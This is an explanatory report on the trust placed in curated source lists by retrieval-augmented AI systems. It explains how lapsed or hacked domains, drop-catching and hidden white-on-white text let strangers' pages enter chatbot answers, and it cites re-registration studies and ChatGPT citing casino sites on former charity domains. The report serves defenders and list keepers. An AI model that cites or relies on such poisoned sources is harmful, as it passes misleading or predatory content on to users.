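# Trust and integrity of curated source lists used by retrieval-augmented AI

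## What is a curated source list, and what does an AI system trust when it uses one?

A curated source list is a set of sources that people have chosen and vouched for. Librarians, publishers and encyclopedia editors kept such lists long before chatbots existed, mainly to save readers the work of judging every journal or website themselves. AI systems that answer questions from documents they retrieve now use these lists as a starting point for telling good documents from bad ones. But a list records a judgement someone made on a particular day, usually about a web address, and the content at that address can change afterwards while the list stays the same.

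### Answering from fetched documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question, rather than its training alone. Software searches for relevant documents and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites the documents it used.

Two pieces of machinery usually do the finding. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a passage, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search index is a table, built in advance, that lets software find matching documents without reading the whole collection again for every question. (A journal index is something else, a catalogue of journals that people have approved.)

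A public service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union is a simple example. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of running it. The first uses the service's own archive of articles, all written by experts and approved by editors. Software converts the question and every article into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and selects the articles whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It passes them to one of Google's Gemini models, which answers the question and cites them. In the second, the model searches the open web itself and cites the pages it chooses.

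Commercial chatbots mostly work in the second way. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude models determine from the request whether a search is needed, Anthropic's servers run it and return the results, and the cycle can repeat several times before the final answer. Each result includes an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and the content, but no field records who operates the site. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar loop, in which the model can also open a page and search for a phrase inside it. Developers can ask OpenAI for the full set of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the set it cites, so a document may influence an answer without being cited. A curated list can limit which sources the system may use before it ranks them, or favor some sources during ranking.

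### Three lists

Scopus is a database of research abstracts and citations owned by the publisher Elsevier. A board of outside experts reviews a journal before it is admitted. To be considered, the journal must practise peer review and describe the procedure publicly, hold a registered ISSN (the serial number that identifies a periodical) and publish an ethics statement. The board then weighs factors such as the standing of the editors, how often other work in Scopus cites the journal, and whether issues come out on time. Elsevier sends a journal back to the board when researchers raise well-founded complaints or when software detects odd publishing patterns. The board can then stop Scopus from adding the journal's new articles, though those already in the database normally stay.

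An approved-domain list in a chatbot's settings is much less formal. ChatGPT has a "deep research" feature that compiles a cited report, and OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains how users can enter the websites it should use. Users can restrict research to those sites, which makes the list an allowlist (the only domains from which the system may retrieve), or have ChatGPT give them more weight while still searching the rest of the web. Developers who build on these models can set an allowlist in code. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains and includes their subdomains, so a developer who lists a university's domain also allows any departmental or student sites under it. Anthropic also accepts narrower entries that name a path within a site, and lets an organisation's administrator restrict the searchable domains for everyone in it. No board reviews these lists, so each entry depends on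 the judgement of whoever typed it, who may have spent only a few seconds on it.

The references of a Wikipedia article are also a curated list, although the editors who build it may not think of it as one. Editors add links so that readers can verify an article's claims (Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha, 2022, *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia*), and any user can change those links later. An editor who adds a link vouches only that one page supports one statement. Someone who harvests the domains from Wikipedia's references and treats them all as trustworthy is assuming much more than the editors vouched for.

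### What the keeper of a list claims

The keeper of a list makes three claims by adding an entry, usually without stating them. They concern identity (this address belongs to this source), quality (the source is good), and currency (what the keeper found on the day of listing is still true). An AI system "trusts" a list only in the sense that its answers depend on all three claims being right, and any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

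Suppose a small learned society publishes a journal, the *Review of Upland Hydrology*, on its own website, and an index lists the journal.

Identity fails if the indexer copies a journal's address from an email sent by someone who had built a lookalike site. The journal is as good as the indexer believed, and nothing has changed since it was listed, but the entry has led to the wrong site from the start. A more thorough review of the journal would not have helped, because the reviewers could have read and approved real issues and still sent readers to the impostor.

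Now suppose the address is correct and the same people have always run the journal, but the peer review is fake and the editors print whatever authors pay for. In this case the indexer has misjudged the journal's quality, and the address would still pass every technical check.

The third example is a failure of currency. The indexer gets the address right and judges the journal fairly, but two years later the society forgets to renew its domain and a stranger registers it. Or the journal stays at the same domain, but the society sells it to a firm that drops peer review. The first change makes the identity claim false, and the second makes the quality claim false. Currency is therefore the claim that the other two still hold. It is harder for a keeper to guarantee, because careful checking on the day of listing can establish who runs an address and whether a journal is good, but not whether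 either will still be true in two years.

Wikipedia's editors treat a source as separate from its web address. Wikipedia's page *Link rot/Usurpations* covers cited sites that spammers or fraudsters have taken over, typically after the domain expired. If there is no archived copy but a reader could still check the citation offline, as with a printed newspaper, the editor deletes the address and keeps the citation, because the source itself is as good as before.

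Currency can also mean how up to date a source's content is. Einarsson and colleagues use the word this way and treat it as separate from trustworthiness. Experts wrote the articles in their Icelandic archive between 2011 and 2013, and nobody has updated them since. The site is still the right one and the articles are as carefully made as ever, so a list entry for the archive would pass a check, but a reader who asks about events in 2026 may get a stale answer. Conversely, a page may be up to date but belong to a new and dishonest owner.

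### Addresses, copies and crawls

How much harm an outdated list does depends on what it stores. A pointer list stores addresses, so a system gets whatever content each address serves at the time it fetches it. A snapshot is a stored copy of the content from a known time.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, set out the difference precisely. They were writing about collections for training models, many of them lists of image addresses, but the structure carries over to retrieval. Each entry is a pair (*u*, *c*), where *u* is an address and *c* is some accompanying note, such as a label or a caption. The keeper looked at the address at time *t*. A user fetches it at some later time *t′*. Write *x*(*u*, *t*) for what the address serves at time *t*. Then:

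- the keeper vouched for *x*(*u*, *t*);
- the user receives *x*(*u*, *t′*);
- nothing in a plain pointer list makes the two equal.

The note *c* does not change either, so a favourable description stays attached to the address even if the content there changes. Carlini and colleagues observe that people tend to treat such a list as though its content were fixed, when only the addresses are fixed.

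Keepers still have decent reasons to publish pointers rather than copies. Copies take up storage, they can raise privacy problems, and copyright often forbids sharing them. Copyright is probably the most important reason for a list of journals or news sites.

A snapshot does not depend on the source's web address, so a later change in the site's ownership cannot alter it. But the copy can become outdated, and it keeps any errors the page had when it was copied. If a vandal alters an encyclopedia page just before someone copies it, the vandalism remains in the copy after editors have repaired the live page.

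A web crawl also differs in who chose its contents. A program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and nobody has vouched for the individual pages. Because the program stores the content, a crawl can also be a snapshot. Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, is regularly released in this form. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American NSA wrote jointly with the FBI and with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, says that a crawl lacks both trusted curators who could notice a malicious edit and an original vetted version to compare with later ones. The guidance uses the word "curated" too loosely for this report's purposes, applying it to LAION-2B, a pointer list of images and captions too large for people to have checked every entry. Such a list is better described as a web-scale collection, meaning a very large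 body of pages or images gathered mostly by machine.

Some curated lists combine pointers with stored content. An allowlist of domains is purely a pointer list, since it names whole sites and stores nothing about what was on them. Scopus is mixed, because Elsevier's AI features for it answer from stored titles, abstracts and keywords, while a reader who wants the full article has to go to the journal's current site. Wikipedia's references are also mixed, but less systematically. InternetArchiveBot tests the links in articles and, when one is broken, adds a link to the archived copy made closest to the date when the editor added the reference. That is the right copy to choose, because it is the nearest to what the editor saw. But the bot counts a link as broken only if the site fails to return a normal response, and Nyayachavadi and colleagues point out that a normal response does not mean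 the cited page is still there. The address may lead to a placeholder on a parked domain or to an unrelated page.

The same allowlist can apply to live pages or saved copies. For agents built on its models, OpenAI offers a "live" search mode, which fetches pages from the internet, and a "cached" mode, which searches only saved web content. Developers can supply the same list of allowed domains in both. Cached search can be safer, but only if the search company saved the page before the site became untrustworthy, since a copy saved after a change of ownership contains the new owner's page.

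### A domain name is a lease

All of this matters more because an address does not belong to its holder permanently. A domain name is a memorable label that the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into the numerical address of a computer, and the holder pays to use it for a fixed period. *Renewing Domain Names* (2018), published by ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the DNS worldwide, gives the typical period as one to ten years. The holder must renew through a registrar, the company that handles the registration, or risk losing the name and the website and email that run on it.

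auDA's *What You Buy When You Buy a Domain Name (Licence)* (2018) is blunter. auDA administers Australia's domains, and it holds that nobody can own a domain name at all: people speak of buying one, but what they get is a licence to use the DNS under a name of their choice for a set time. Courts in some countries have treated registrations as a kind of property, so the legal position is less uniform than that. For the keeper of a list the legal label makes little difference, because the registration runs out either way.

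When a domain name's registration expires, the name can become available again after a series of grace periods. ICANN's *About Lost Domain Names* explains that registration is then generally first come, first served. ICANN has no authority to return a name to its former holder, who can negotiate with the new holder, wait for the name to lapse again, go to court, or in limited circumstances bring a trademark complaint. Having run a respected journal at the address gives the former holder no automatic claim to it. No step in the process alerts the people who have put the address on a list, who often know neither holder.

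### What a secure connection shows

Most websites now use "https" addresses, which indicate a secure connection, but a secure connection does not reveal that a site has changed hands.

A secure connection relies on a certificate, a small signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers accept, issues the certificate after the applicant demonstrates control of the domain, usually by placing a particular file on the site or a particular record in the DNS. When a browser or retrieval program connects, it checks that the certificate names the right domain, that the signature is valid and that the server holds the matching key. If these checks pass, the program has reached a server that acts for whoever controls the domain, and nobody has altered the page in transit. The authority checked control when it issued the certificate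 or shortly before, so the certificate is evidence of recent control, which for most purposes is as good as evidence of current control.

The certificate does not show who controlled the domain when an indexer listed it. A stranger who registers the lapsed domain name of the *Review of Upland Hydrology* can get a valid certificate within minutes, often for free, because they now control the name. Some certificates also name a legally registered organisation that the certificate authority has looked up, but software that fetches pages usually accepts certificates without this check.

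Two separate links therefore connect the journal to the text that an AI system reads. The list entry links the journal to a domain as of the day someone made the entry, while the certificate links that domain to a server at the time of the connection. A program that requires secure connections checks only the second link. It correctly fetches the stranger's pages without a warning, because the connection is valid.

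## How does a retrieval-augmented system choose its sources?

A retrieval-augmented system that searches the web may start from billions of pages and end with about ten citations. It rewrites the question as searches, fetches candidate documents, reranks them, opens some of the pages and decides which to cite. In nearly all of this work, the system is comparing one piece of text with another. Who published a document matters at only a few points, and the system's developer controls only some of them.

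### Turning the question into searches

A user's question often makes a poor search query because it may be long or depend on earlier messages, so the model writes its own queries. Google says its Gemini models write one query or several. For a question about the Euro 2024 football championship, a model might search once for the winner and again for the score of the final. According to Anthropic, looking up a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more.

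The wording of the search query affects which sources can turn up. Suppose someone asks whether restoring peat bogs reduces flooding. A query containing "peak discharge" will tend to find research papers, while "do bogs stop floods" will tend to find popular articles. The model can also add the name of a journal or agency to the query, but this only matches the name, so it can also find an impostor's site that displays the same one.

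### Matching words and meanings

The system then fetches candidate documents. Many systems combine two methods, one of which is word matching. It scores a document higher the more often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for the document's length. Word matching finds exact names and serial numbers well, but a search for "bog" can miss a paper that only uses the word "mire".

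Embeddings deal with that problem, since they represent meaning rather than exact words. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For a question **q** and a document **d**, each a list of *n* numbers:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖**q**‖ × ‖**d**‖)

Here ‖**q**‖ is the length of **q**, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the two lists point in more similar directions.

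Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the question about peat and floods be **q** = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. An article on the subject in the *Review of Upland Hydrology* is **a** = (2, 3, 6), and a gardening page about peat compost is **b** = (6, 2, 3). Both have length 7. Then:

- cos(**q**, **a**) = (2 + 6 + 12) / 21 ≈ 0.95
- cos(**q**, **b**) = (6 + 4 + 6) / 21 ≈ 0.76

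The software correctly ranks the article above the gardening page. Suppose a stranger copies the article onto another site and changes one number in the results. The copy's embedding will be almost the same as the original's, so it will also score about 0.95. The formula doesn't take the publisher into account, and neither does word matching unless the query happens to contain the publisher's name.

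This does little harm in a closed, edited collection such as the Icelandic archive. On the open web, any judgement about sources has to come from the search engine's ranking.

### Reranking, reading and citing

The first round of matching is fast but rough, because it relies on embeddings and word counts computed in advance. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and scores the pair again. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the system reranks only the best candidates from the first round. A reranker usually receives only text, but a developer can add a score for the source at this point.

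In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can also write and run a short program that filters the search results before they enter its context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. This filtering is meant to remove irrelevant material and save money, and it does not check who runs a site.

The model can then open promising pages. It has their addresses and titles at this point and may favour a domain familiar from its training, so a source's identity can affect the choice, but only through what the model has learned to associate with the name. Space also limits how much the model can read, so a reliable page far down the ranking may never reach it. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search material, but no setting guarantees a particular number of sources.

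When the model writes its answer, it attaches sources to particular sentences. Google's cloud service also returns a confidence score for each match between a sentence and a source. In a sample answer about Chicago's weather, a sentence on temperatures scores 0.87 against its source, and a sentence on rain scores 0.63 and 0.65 against two sources. These scores measure how well a page supports a sentence, so a false sentence can still score well if the page contains the same error.

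### Four places to use a trusted list

A developer can apply a list of trusted domains in the search tool, in the ranking, in the prompt or after the system generates an answer.

A hard filter in the search tool removes every unlisted domain before the model sees any results. It is the most reliable way to exclude unknown sources, but it also makes the system depend heavily on each listed site. If one becomes untrustworthy, few other sources remain to contradict it. A filter also does not affect what the model learned in training. By default, OpenAI's models can answer without searching, although developers can require a search.

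A system can also use a curated list to weight its ranking, which is less strict than excluding unlisted sources. It gives each source a score in advance, called a reliability prior, that moves the source's documents up or down in the results. An unlisted page can still rank first if it fits the question much better, so the system keeps the open web's coverage but also lets in more of its low-quality pages. A favoured site keeps its ranking bonus when it changes owners.

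The third option is to write the preference into the prompt. In a sample request for a report on the drug semaglutide, OpenAI asks the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the prompt in one of their Icelandic tests. An instruction can express distinctions that a list of domains cannot, such as "use company reports only for sales figures". But no software enforces the instruction, and the model has to guess at qualities such as peer review from a page's appearance.

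Finally, software can compare an answer's sources with the list after the model has finished, then flag the answer or request another. This check needs a full record of what the model read, so OpenAI's list of consulted addresses is more useful than the citations alone. Anthropic lets developers omit search results from the response once Claude's filtering program has used them, but doing so discards part of that record. If a citation fails the check, the system has to write the answer again without that page, because the page may already have shaped the answer and deleting the citation would not fix that.

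All four methods identify a source by its domain name. If someone else takes over a listed domain, their pages get through the filter, receive the extra weight, satisfy the instruction and pass the check.

### What developers can filter

The main providers differ in how they let developers filter sources. OpenAI and Anthropic accept lists of allowed domains, but Google's search tool does not. Google's developer reference describes only a list of excluded domains, limited to 2,000 by default, which works on Google's cloud platform but not in the simpler Gemini interface.

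Developers on the cloud platform who want an allowlist can switch to a partner's search engine. One partner, Exa, accepts up to 1,200 domains to include or exclude, according to Google's *Grounding with Exa web search*. Developers can also have the model search a store of their own documents instead of the web, as Google's *Grounding API* describes. TanStack, which makes programming tools for web developers, documents a limit of 20 entries in its connector to Perplexity's search.

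| Search tool | Allowed domains | Blocked domains | What an entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | The domain and its subdomains |
| Anthropic's *Server tools* | Yes; a very long list causes an error | Yes, but not together with an allowlist | The domain and its subdomains, one subdomain, or a path |
| Google Search | No | 2,000 by default | A domain |
| Google with Exa | Up to 1,200 | Up to 1,200 | A domain |
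| Perplexity, through TanStack | Up to 20 | Up to 20, but not together with an allowlist | A hostname, a path or a whole domain ending |

Domain filters do not always work as developers might expect. OpenAI's filters work only in its newer interface, and an older version of the search tool does not support them. In Anthropic's tools, an entry for "example.com" covers "docs.example.com", but an entry for "docs.example.com" does not cover the main site or its other subdomains. Entries with a path, such as "example.com/blog", work in Anthropic's search tool but never match in its separate tool for fetching whole pages, which compares only domains. A developer who allows only one section of a site can therefore search that section but not fetch pages from it. If the developer blocks the section instead, search leaves it out, but Claude can still fetch its pages.

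The broadest entries in a source list are whole domain endings. Perplexity's filter accepts them, and Google's *Grounding with Parallel Web Search* lets developers exclude endings such as ".gov" or ".edu" when they use Parallel, another search partner. How selective an ending is depends on who can register under it. Only American government bodies can hold ".gov" names, but anyone can register a ".org" name, so a ".org" ending is almost no evidence that a source is reliable.

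Filters can also fail, though the evidence is thin. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests. The number varied between rounds, from 5 to 65. Someone else could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later rounds. One report does not establish a fault, but it is a reason for developers to compare the consulted addresses with their list even when a filter is on.

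### What AI search engines cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, examined what ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cite when people search without a filter, as most do. They asked each engine 712 questions through its ordinary website: 280 on the environment, 257 on health and 175 on politics. The health and politics questions came from a collection of real queries to AI search engines in spring 2025, and the environmental ones came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023. All the questions were in English, and they left out any about other countries.

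The engines gave 2,848 answers, of which 8.8% had no citations. The rest cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. ChatGPT cited the most, about 15 per answer, and the other engines cited seven or eight.

The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, and Wikipedia alone received 3.6%, while 59.1% of domains appeared only once. Because more than three quarters of the citations went to sites outside the top 25, restricting these engines to a short list of familiar domains would replace most of the evidence they now use.

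The study also shows that a domain can reveal little about an author. Government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, but about two fifths of that third went to PubMed Central, which the researchers counted as a government site. The US National Institutes of Health runs PubMed Central as an archive of articles from many journals, so the government hosts the articles but did not write most of them.

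The main purpose of the audit was to find pages written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 3,056 pages, or 16%. Flagged pages made up 27.8% of what Copilot cited, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share may be higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models, but it was less reliable on 105 articles from news and lifestyle sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If AI wrote all of those articles, Pangram missed about 31% of them. Its reliability on other kinds of page, such as advocacy sites, is less certain, and none of the 200 flagged pages that the researchers checked by hand carried a notice that could confirm the result.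 The 16% is evidence that the engines do little to screen out machine-written pages, but it is not an error rate, because the researchers did not test whether the flagged pages were accurate.

For someone who keeps a source list, the location of the flagged pages matters more than their number. Only 2.9% of them were on the 25 most cited domains, which suggests that a list of well-known sites would exclude most of this material. Some would still get through, because Pangram also flagged pages on Reddit, PubMed Central, the government site earth.gov and the *Times of India*'s site, so approving a domain does not establish the quality of every page on it.

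### The same question, different sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos's figures describe one set of answers, but an engine can cite different sources when someone repeats a question. Sielinski (2026) measured this variation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*. Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, had ChatGPT write 200 queries on each of three consumer topics: bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins. Sielinski then ran every query on Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT once a day for nine days in February 2026.

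Sielinski compared pairs of answers to the same query using the Jaccard index, which is the number of domains both answers cite divided by the number of distinct domains they cite in total. If one answer cites domains A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four domains and score 0.5. The median was 0.50 for Perplexity, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.29 to 0.31 for Gemini, depending on the topic. Gemini almost never cited the same set of domains twice. On SearchGPT, 6% to 9% of pairs had no domain in common.

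Most of this variation must come from the engines rather than from changes to the web pages. Sielinski stored a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the text does, for each page that the software could read. Most of the leading sites' pages stayed the same from one day to the next. Citation shares also moved during a four-hour test that repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes, which left little time for pages to change. In that test, the share of SearchGPT's citations that went to Tom's Guide, its most-cited source, ranged from about 9.4% to 12.5%. The topics were all consumer products and a model wrote the queries, so the exact figures may not hold for medical or political questions.

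On Gemini, between 142 and 157 domains per topic appeared in all nine daily samples, so the variation was not completely random. Hundreds of other domains appeared in just one sample. National Geographic's site received about 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders on the first day and almost none afterwards. A sample from that day alone would have made it look like one of the main sources.

One answer without a bad source is weak evidence that the source list has none. If a compromised site appears in one answer out of five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it. Asking ten times reduces that chance to about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), provided that the runs are independent.

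### Reputation that comes with the search results

Neither study compared the citations with ordinary search results for the same questions, so neither can separate the model's influence on source selection from that of the search engine behind it. The search engine's influence is probably large, because the model can choose only from what it receives. In Google's description of search for AI agents, a separate service sends the queries to the Google Search index, retrieves pages and snippets, and adds them to the model's context before the model answers.

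Search engines consider the source when they rank pages, and links are one of their oldest signals. They treat a link from one site to another as a kind of recommendation, and give it more weight if many other sites link to the recommending site. This works well as long as the address still hosts the site that earned the links.

Suppose universities and flood agencies have linked to the *Review of Upland Hydrology* for fifteen years, so its pages rank near the top of searches about upland flooding. An AI system that runs such a search receives the first few results, but not the links that raised the journal's ranking or the name of whoever now runs the site. The model cites the journal because its text appears to answer the question.

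If the site has a new owner, the new owner's pages can keep the same high position until the search engine adjusts its ranking. The model may also associate the journal's name with training data from the years when the society still ran it. Google lets developers on its cloud platform block sites it suspects of phishing (imitating a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money), but this filter would be unlikely to catch a site that only publishes bad hydrology under an old name.

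## What happens when a listed site's domain lapses?

A learned society that forgets to renew its journal's domain usually has two or three months to get it back before someone else can register it.

### From expiry to a new holder

Most generic domains, such as .com and .org, follow roughly the same timetable after they expire. *Echoes of the Past*, a study of expired names by Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, describes it as background. The holder commonly has 30 to 45 days to renew without a penalty, then a 30-day redemption period to recover the name, usually for an extra fee. The name then spends five days pending deletion before anyone can register it. If the domain of the *Review of Upland Hydrology* expires on 1 March and the society gets the longer grace period, it can renew until 15 April and redeem the name until 15 May. If it does neither, anyone can register the name on 20 May.

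The organisation that runs each domain ending sets the exact lengths of the periods that follow expiry. Operators of country domains have more freedom, and some offer no redemption period, so a journal at a national address may have much less time to recover its domain.

Registrars of generic domains must warn the holder and put up an expiry notice at the domain's web address. But the warnings may go to an email account that nobody reads any more. Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security, lists forgotten accounts, departed employees and company mergers among the usual reasons for losing a domain, and it lost one of its own after missing a few emails. Infoblox declined to buy it back from the new holder for $40,000, and by August 2026 the asking price was over $52,000.

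Once released, a domain that someone wants may be available for less than a second. "Drop-catching" services track domains that are close to deletion and try to register them the moment they become available, for customers who ordered them in advance. If several customers want the same name, the service auctions it. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains* (2026), one such service, DropCatch.com, says 60,000 to 85,000 ".com" and ".net" names are released each day, and its software sends hundreds of purchase attempts at once.

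Some registrars also auction expiring names before deletion and show bidders details such as a name's age and past traffic. A name sold this way typically keeps its original creation date, so the public record looks as though the name never changed hands.

### Residual trust

Whoever registers a lapsed domain also gets its residual trust, which is the links, traffic and reputation that stay attached to a domain after its owner has lost it. Residual trust includes the search ranking that old links support, the email that people still send to the domain, and the better treatment that some security products give to older domains. It also includes a place on a curated source list.

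If a listed domain lapses and someone else registers it, a list that stores only the domain name doesn't show the change. The public registration record usually does, because a name registered again after deletion gets a new creation date. But a typical source list doesn't include an earlier creation date for comparison, and software doesn't need to look up the date to fetch a page.

A lapsed domain can go unnoticed for years, even when large organisations depend on it. Infoblox describes a marketing start-up that delivered files to other companies' websites from its own domain. A larger company bought the start-up, and the domain later expired. Major media sites still had the old addresses embedded in their pages, and apparently nobody noticed that they returned nothing for years. In February 2026 an actor that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel registered the domain and began sending the media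 sites' visitors to malware. A check of the media sites' own registrations would have found nothing wrong, because those sites had not changed hands.

Buyers also pay for the trust that an expired domain retains. Infoblox estimates that another actor, Sable Squirrel, has spent more than $7 million on expired domains for their traffic and standing with search engines. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* adds that the figure is an extrapolation and that the actor controls more than 10,000 domains, most of which support a network of pirated Vietnamese-language sports broadcasts that steers viewers towards gambling. That is on the order of $700 a domain, many times the price of an unused name. A buyer like this could bid on a journal's lapsed domain just because universities had linked to it for fifteen years, without knowing that the journal existed or that any AI system trusts it.

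### How often lapsed names come back

The best recent measurement is a study that Muzammil and colleagues presented in February 2026 at MADWeb, a web security workshop held with the NDSS conference. They built EchoLoc, a system for finding re-registered domains that people or their software still contact. It ran for 32 days from 11 July 2025. Infoblox supplied the data, including records of which domains its customers' computers had looked up. Each customer is an organisation that may have thousands of employees.

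EchoLoc uses creation dates to infer that a domain has been re-registered. It picks out names that appear to be new from a feed of WHOIS records, which are public records of domain registrations, and searches older records for the same names. If an older record has an earlier creation date, someone held the name before, let it expire and lost it.

| Stage | Number of domains |
|---|---|
| New registrations in the feed | 144.6 million |
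| Re-registrations among them | 1.5 million |
| Re-registered names that customers looked up | 66,000 |
| Malicious sites among those | 9,171 |

Infoblox already had about 43,000 of the 66,000 names in its threat records and had classed about 5,300 of them as malicious. EchoLoc assessed the other 23,000. It took screenshots and copies of the pages' code, then grouped sites that looked alike so that it could assess one site and apply the result to the whole group. OpenAI's GPT-4o model gave each assessed site a threat score and a category. A separate classifier combined these with other features of the page to make the final classification. A security professional had labelled 2,000 sites to train and test the classifier. In the test, 95% of the sites it flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious sites.

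This added 3,841 malicious sites to those Infoblox knew about, bringing the malicious total to 13.9% of the re-registered names that customers looked up. GPT-4o categorised 3,039 of the added sites as gambling, 312 as adult sites and 308 as scams. Gambling's share is large partly because the researchers told the classifier to treat it as a high-risk category.

Some of the sites had long and respectable histories. A golf club registered one domain in 1998 and used it for nearly two decades, but the domain now offers an unofficial slot-machine app. A site about books on clothing, also from 1998, has become a directory of Vietnamese bookmakers. The official site of ICDL, an academic conference of the engineering association IEEE, is closer to what a curated source list might contain. Its domain dated from 2023 and now hosts gambling too.

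For an AI system, though, a gambling page may be one of the less harmful replacements for a journal's site. If the *Review*'s domain became a casino site, its pages would rarely match a question about peat and floods. A buyer who kept publishing articles about flooding would be a bigger problem, because the system could retrieve them to answer that question. EchoLoc would probably class such a site as benign, since it rates educational sites as low-risk. The 9,171 sites are mostly a danger to people who visit them, and the study doesn't estimate how many lapsed domains could mislead a system that answers questions.

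The study also gives a rough idea of how much traffic a lapsed domain keeps. About 80% of the newly found malicious domains received about 100 lookups or fewer, while a few received tens of thousands or more. The busiest, which had delivered files for many other websites, received 2.25 million lookups from 1,121 organisations. These totals include lookups made before the domains were re-registered, so they overstate the traffic a new holder inherits.

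The newly found malicious sites included 1.1% of re-registered ".org" names and 0.3% of re-registered ".com" names. This is worrying for people who maintain source lists, because many charities and learned societies use ".org". But EchoLoc examined a site only if a customer had looked it up, so the difference may mean only that old ".org" sites keep more of their visitors.

### What the dates cannot show

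EchoLoc detects when a domain is registered again, but not whether its holder has changed. Registrars usually hide registrants' names, so Muzammil and colleagues had to assume that every re-registration was a change of holder. They argue that this is reasonable because the old holder has had weeks to renew. It probably is for most names, but a society that missed every warning could still register its own domain again on the day it was released, and this would appear in the data as a re-registration.

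Missing a real change of holder may matter more than reporting a false one. If a registrar auctions an expired name before it is deleted, the creation date doesn't change, so the method misses the new holder. Many country registries don't publish creation dates, so coverage of national domains is likely to be patchy. About 96% of the re-registered names had no traffic from Infoblox's customers, so EchoLoc never examined their content. Those names could easily include a specialist journal that a few hundred hydrologists read at home or at universities that aren't Infoblox customers.

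Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day in generic domains in the first half of 2026, or about 65,000 with country domains included. EchoLoc's daily average in the summer of 2025 was somewhat lower, at about 46,600. Infoblox compares creation dates with its own record of every domain it has seen. EchoLoc also relies on creation dates, so both counts miss domains sold before deletion.

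EchoLoc and Infoblox found fairly similar numbers of re-registrations per day, but these made up about 1% of the registrations in EchoLoc's feed and nearly 20% of those Infoblox counted in 2026. The difference is probably in the totals. If Infoblox's 65,000 re-registrations a day are a fifth of all registrations, there are about 325,000 registrations a day, whereas EchoLoc's 144.6 million in 32 days would be 4.5 million a day. EchoLoc's feed probably included many records for domains that already existed. If so, about one in five is the better estimate of how many "new" domains had been registered before.

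Infoblox also tried to find out what happens to these domains, but mostly could not. Registration records seldom show whether a buyer has plans for the site or is an investor holding the name for resale. Some buyers are security researchers who register a domain so that nobody can abuse it. A re-registered domain is therefore a reason to check the site again, but most re-registrations are not attacks.

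### Old domains in ChatGPT's answers

None of these counts shows whether AI systems use the retaken sites, but a July 2025 investigation by Digitaloft, a search marketing agency, found examples of AI systems doing so. Its author asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and bookmakers, then looked at the sites it cited.

One site was on the former domain of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. About 9,100 other domains linked to it, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. The site had since become a list of recommended casinos, including some outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling sites. When asked for the best bookmakers, ChatGPT gave sources that included sites on the former domains of a bag retailer and two charities, one of them for people with drug and alcohol problems.

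Other citations led to sites whose domains had not lapsed. A page on online slots was on the website of a California domestic violence lawyer who was still practising. Similar pages were on the sites of an international coalition of youth organisations and an American summer camp. The summer camp's page had white text on a white background, so a visitor would have seen a blank page, but a program that extracts text would have read the words normally. The author inferred that someone had hacked these sites. This is the most likely explanation, but none of the owners confirmed it.

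List maintainers can detect a change like NVA's by monitoring domains for re-registration, but this would miss a stranger's page on a hacked site whose owner hasn't changed. The lawyer still owned the hacked domain, so its registration record would have looked normal.

The investigation is a set of examples, so it can't show how often ChatGPT cites such pages. The author chose gambling because examples were easy to find there, and did not report how many answers or citations did not include such pages. Digitaloft says there is no question that ChatGPT used the NVA site because of its authority, but did not test this by, for example, comparing it with the same page on a domain that had few links. Recency and relevance may have mattered just as much, since all the cited pages carried dates from the previous month and closely matched the questions. ChatGPT has also changed a good deal since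 July 2025. The examples do show that a change of holder, even with a complete change of subject, did not keep these sites out of ChatGPT's answers.

Casino pages on lapsed domains threaten general chatbots more than specialised research assistants. An assistant that may retrieve only from hydrology journals will seldom get a question about bookmakers. A general chatbot gets every kind of question, so when someone asks about gambling, a casino page can benefit from the reputation of the arts charity that used to own its domain.

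### Dead addresses that search tools still return

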